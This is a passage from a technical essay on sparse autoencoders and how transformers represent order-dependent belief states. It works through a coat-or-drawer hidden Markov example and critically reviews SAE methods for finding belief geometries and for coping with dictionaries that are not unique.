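Suppose that a key is in a coat or a drawer, with equal probability at first, and moves to the other place with probability 0.1 after each token. The token is "clink" with probability 0.8 if the key is in the coat and 0.2 if it is in the drawer, and otherwise it is "silence". After "clink", the belief that the key is in the coat is 0.8. Allowing for a move lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the next token is "silence", the belief becomes:

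(0.74 × 0.2) / (0.74 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.8) ≈ 0.42

If "silence" came first and "clink" second, the belief would be 0.58. The belief therefore depends on token order, as a latent for plot would have to.

With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, look for this shape by fitting a linear map from a transformer's activations to the correct beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that both transformers and recurrent networks represent the shape linearly. These models thus learn an order-dependent signal that a linear readout can recover.

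An SAE might still represent it badly, because uncertainty is not sparse. When the belief is split evenly between the two states, the L1 penalty again favours a merged latent, this time for "coat or drawer", even though the process has no such third state.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, grouped latents with related decoder directions and tested whether each group's combined output filled a triangle or a similar shape. On a small transformer trained on five hidden processes at once, the method found all five without labels. On new data, it recovered the beliefs only partially, with estimates that explained an average of 61% of their variance.

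Levinson then applied the method to a public SAE for Gemma-2-9B and selected 13 groups of latents. If a group encodes a belief, its position in the shape should predict the next token better than any single latent does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one of two samples. In the reported figures, none of three control groups of randomly chosen latents passed, although a caption in the paper lists one pass.

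Three controls are too few to be convincing. If five of the 16 groups had passed by luck, all three controls would still fail about 29% of the time. The controls also had 17 to 51 latents, compared with 4 to 26 in the selected groups, so their best single latent was generally chosen from more candidates and was more likely to score well. The controls scored about as well on steering as most of the selected groups.

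One group did well on both tests and seemed to separate third-person from first-person text, which could help track who is speaking. The other groups mostly concerned grammar or style, and Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary.

For a closer test on stories, researchers could train a small transformer on generated stories in which objects, such as a key, change hands under known rules. They could then compute the correct belief about who has the key at every token. They could compare standard and temporal SAEs by how well a few latents recover that belief and whether different seeds recover it equally well.

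### Using a dictionary that is not unique

Many uses of SAEs don't depend on a true set of features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. The narrativity ablations, for example, can show that certain latents affect a model's stories even if an SAE trained from another seed would divide the same information differently.

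Researchers can also make SAE latents depend less on a single training run. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several GPT-2 SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained an SAE starting from them. Its latents were more stable than those of an ordinary SAE, and it explained nearly as much variance.

Uniqueness matters more for claims that a model lacks a feature or has a certain number of them. The model may still represent the key's location even if one SAE has no latent for it, and it need not have five separate features for the location just because another SAE has five latents. Some researchers have hoped to verify that a model will never lie by listing all its features, but an incomplete or arbitrary dictionary could not support that conclusion.

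Researchers studying narrative latents could repeat the whole search with several seeds and dictionary sizes, then compare the scores on new stories. If every run has a latent or a small group of latents that follows the key, the finding doesn't depend on one dictionary, even if the individual directions differ. If only one run does, they should first check whether the match was due to chance.
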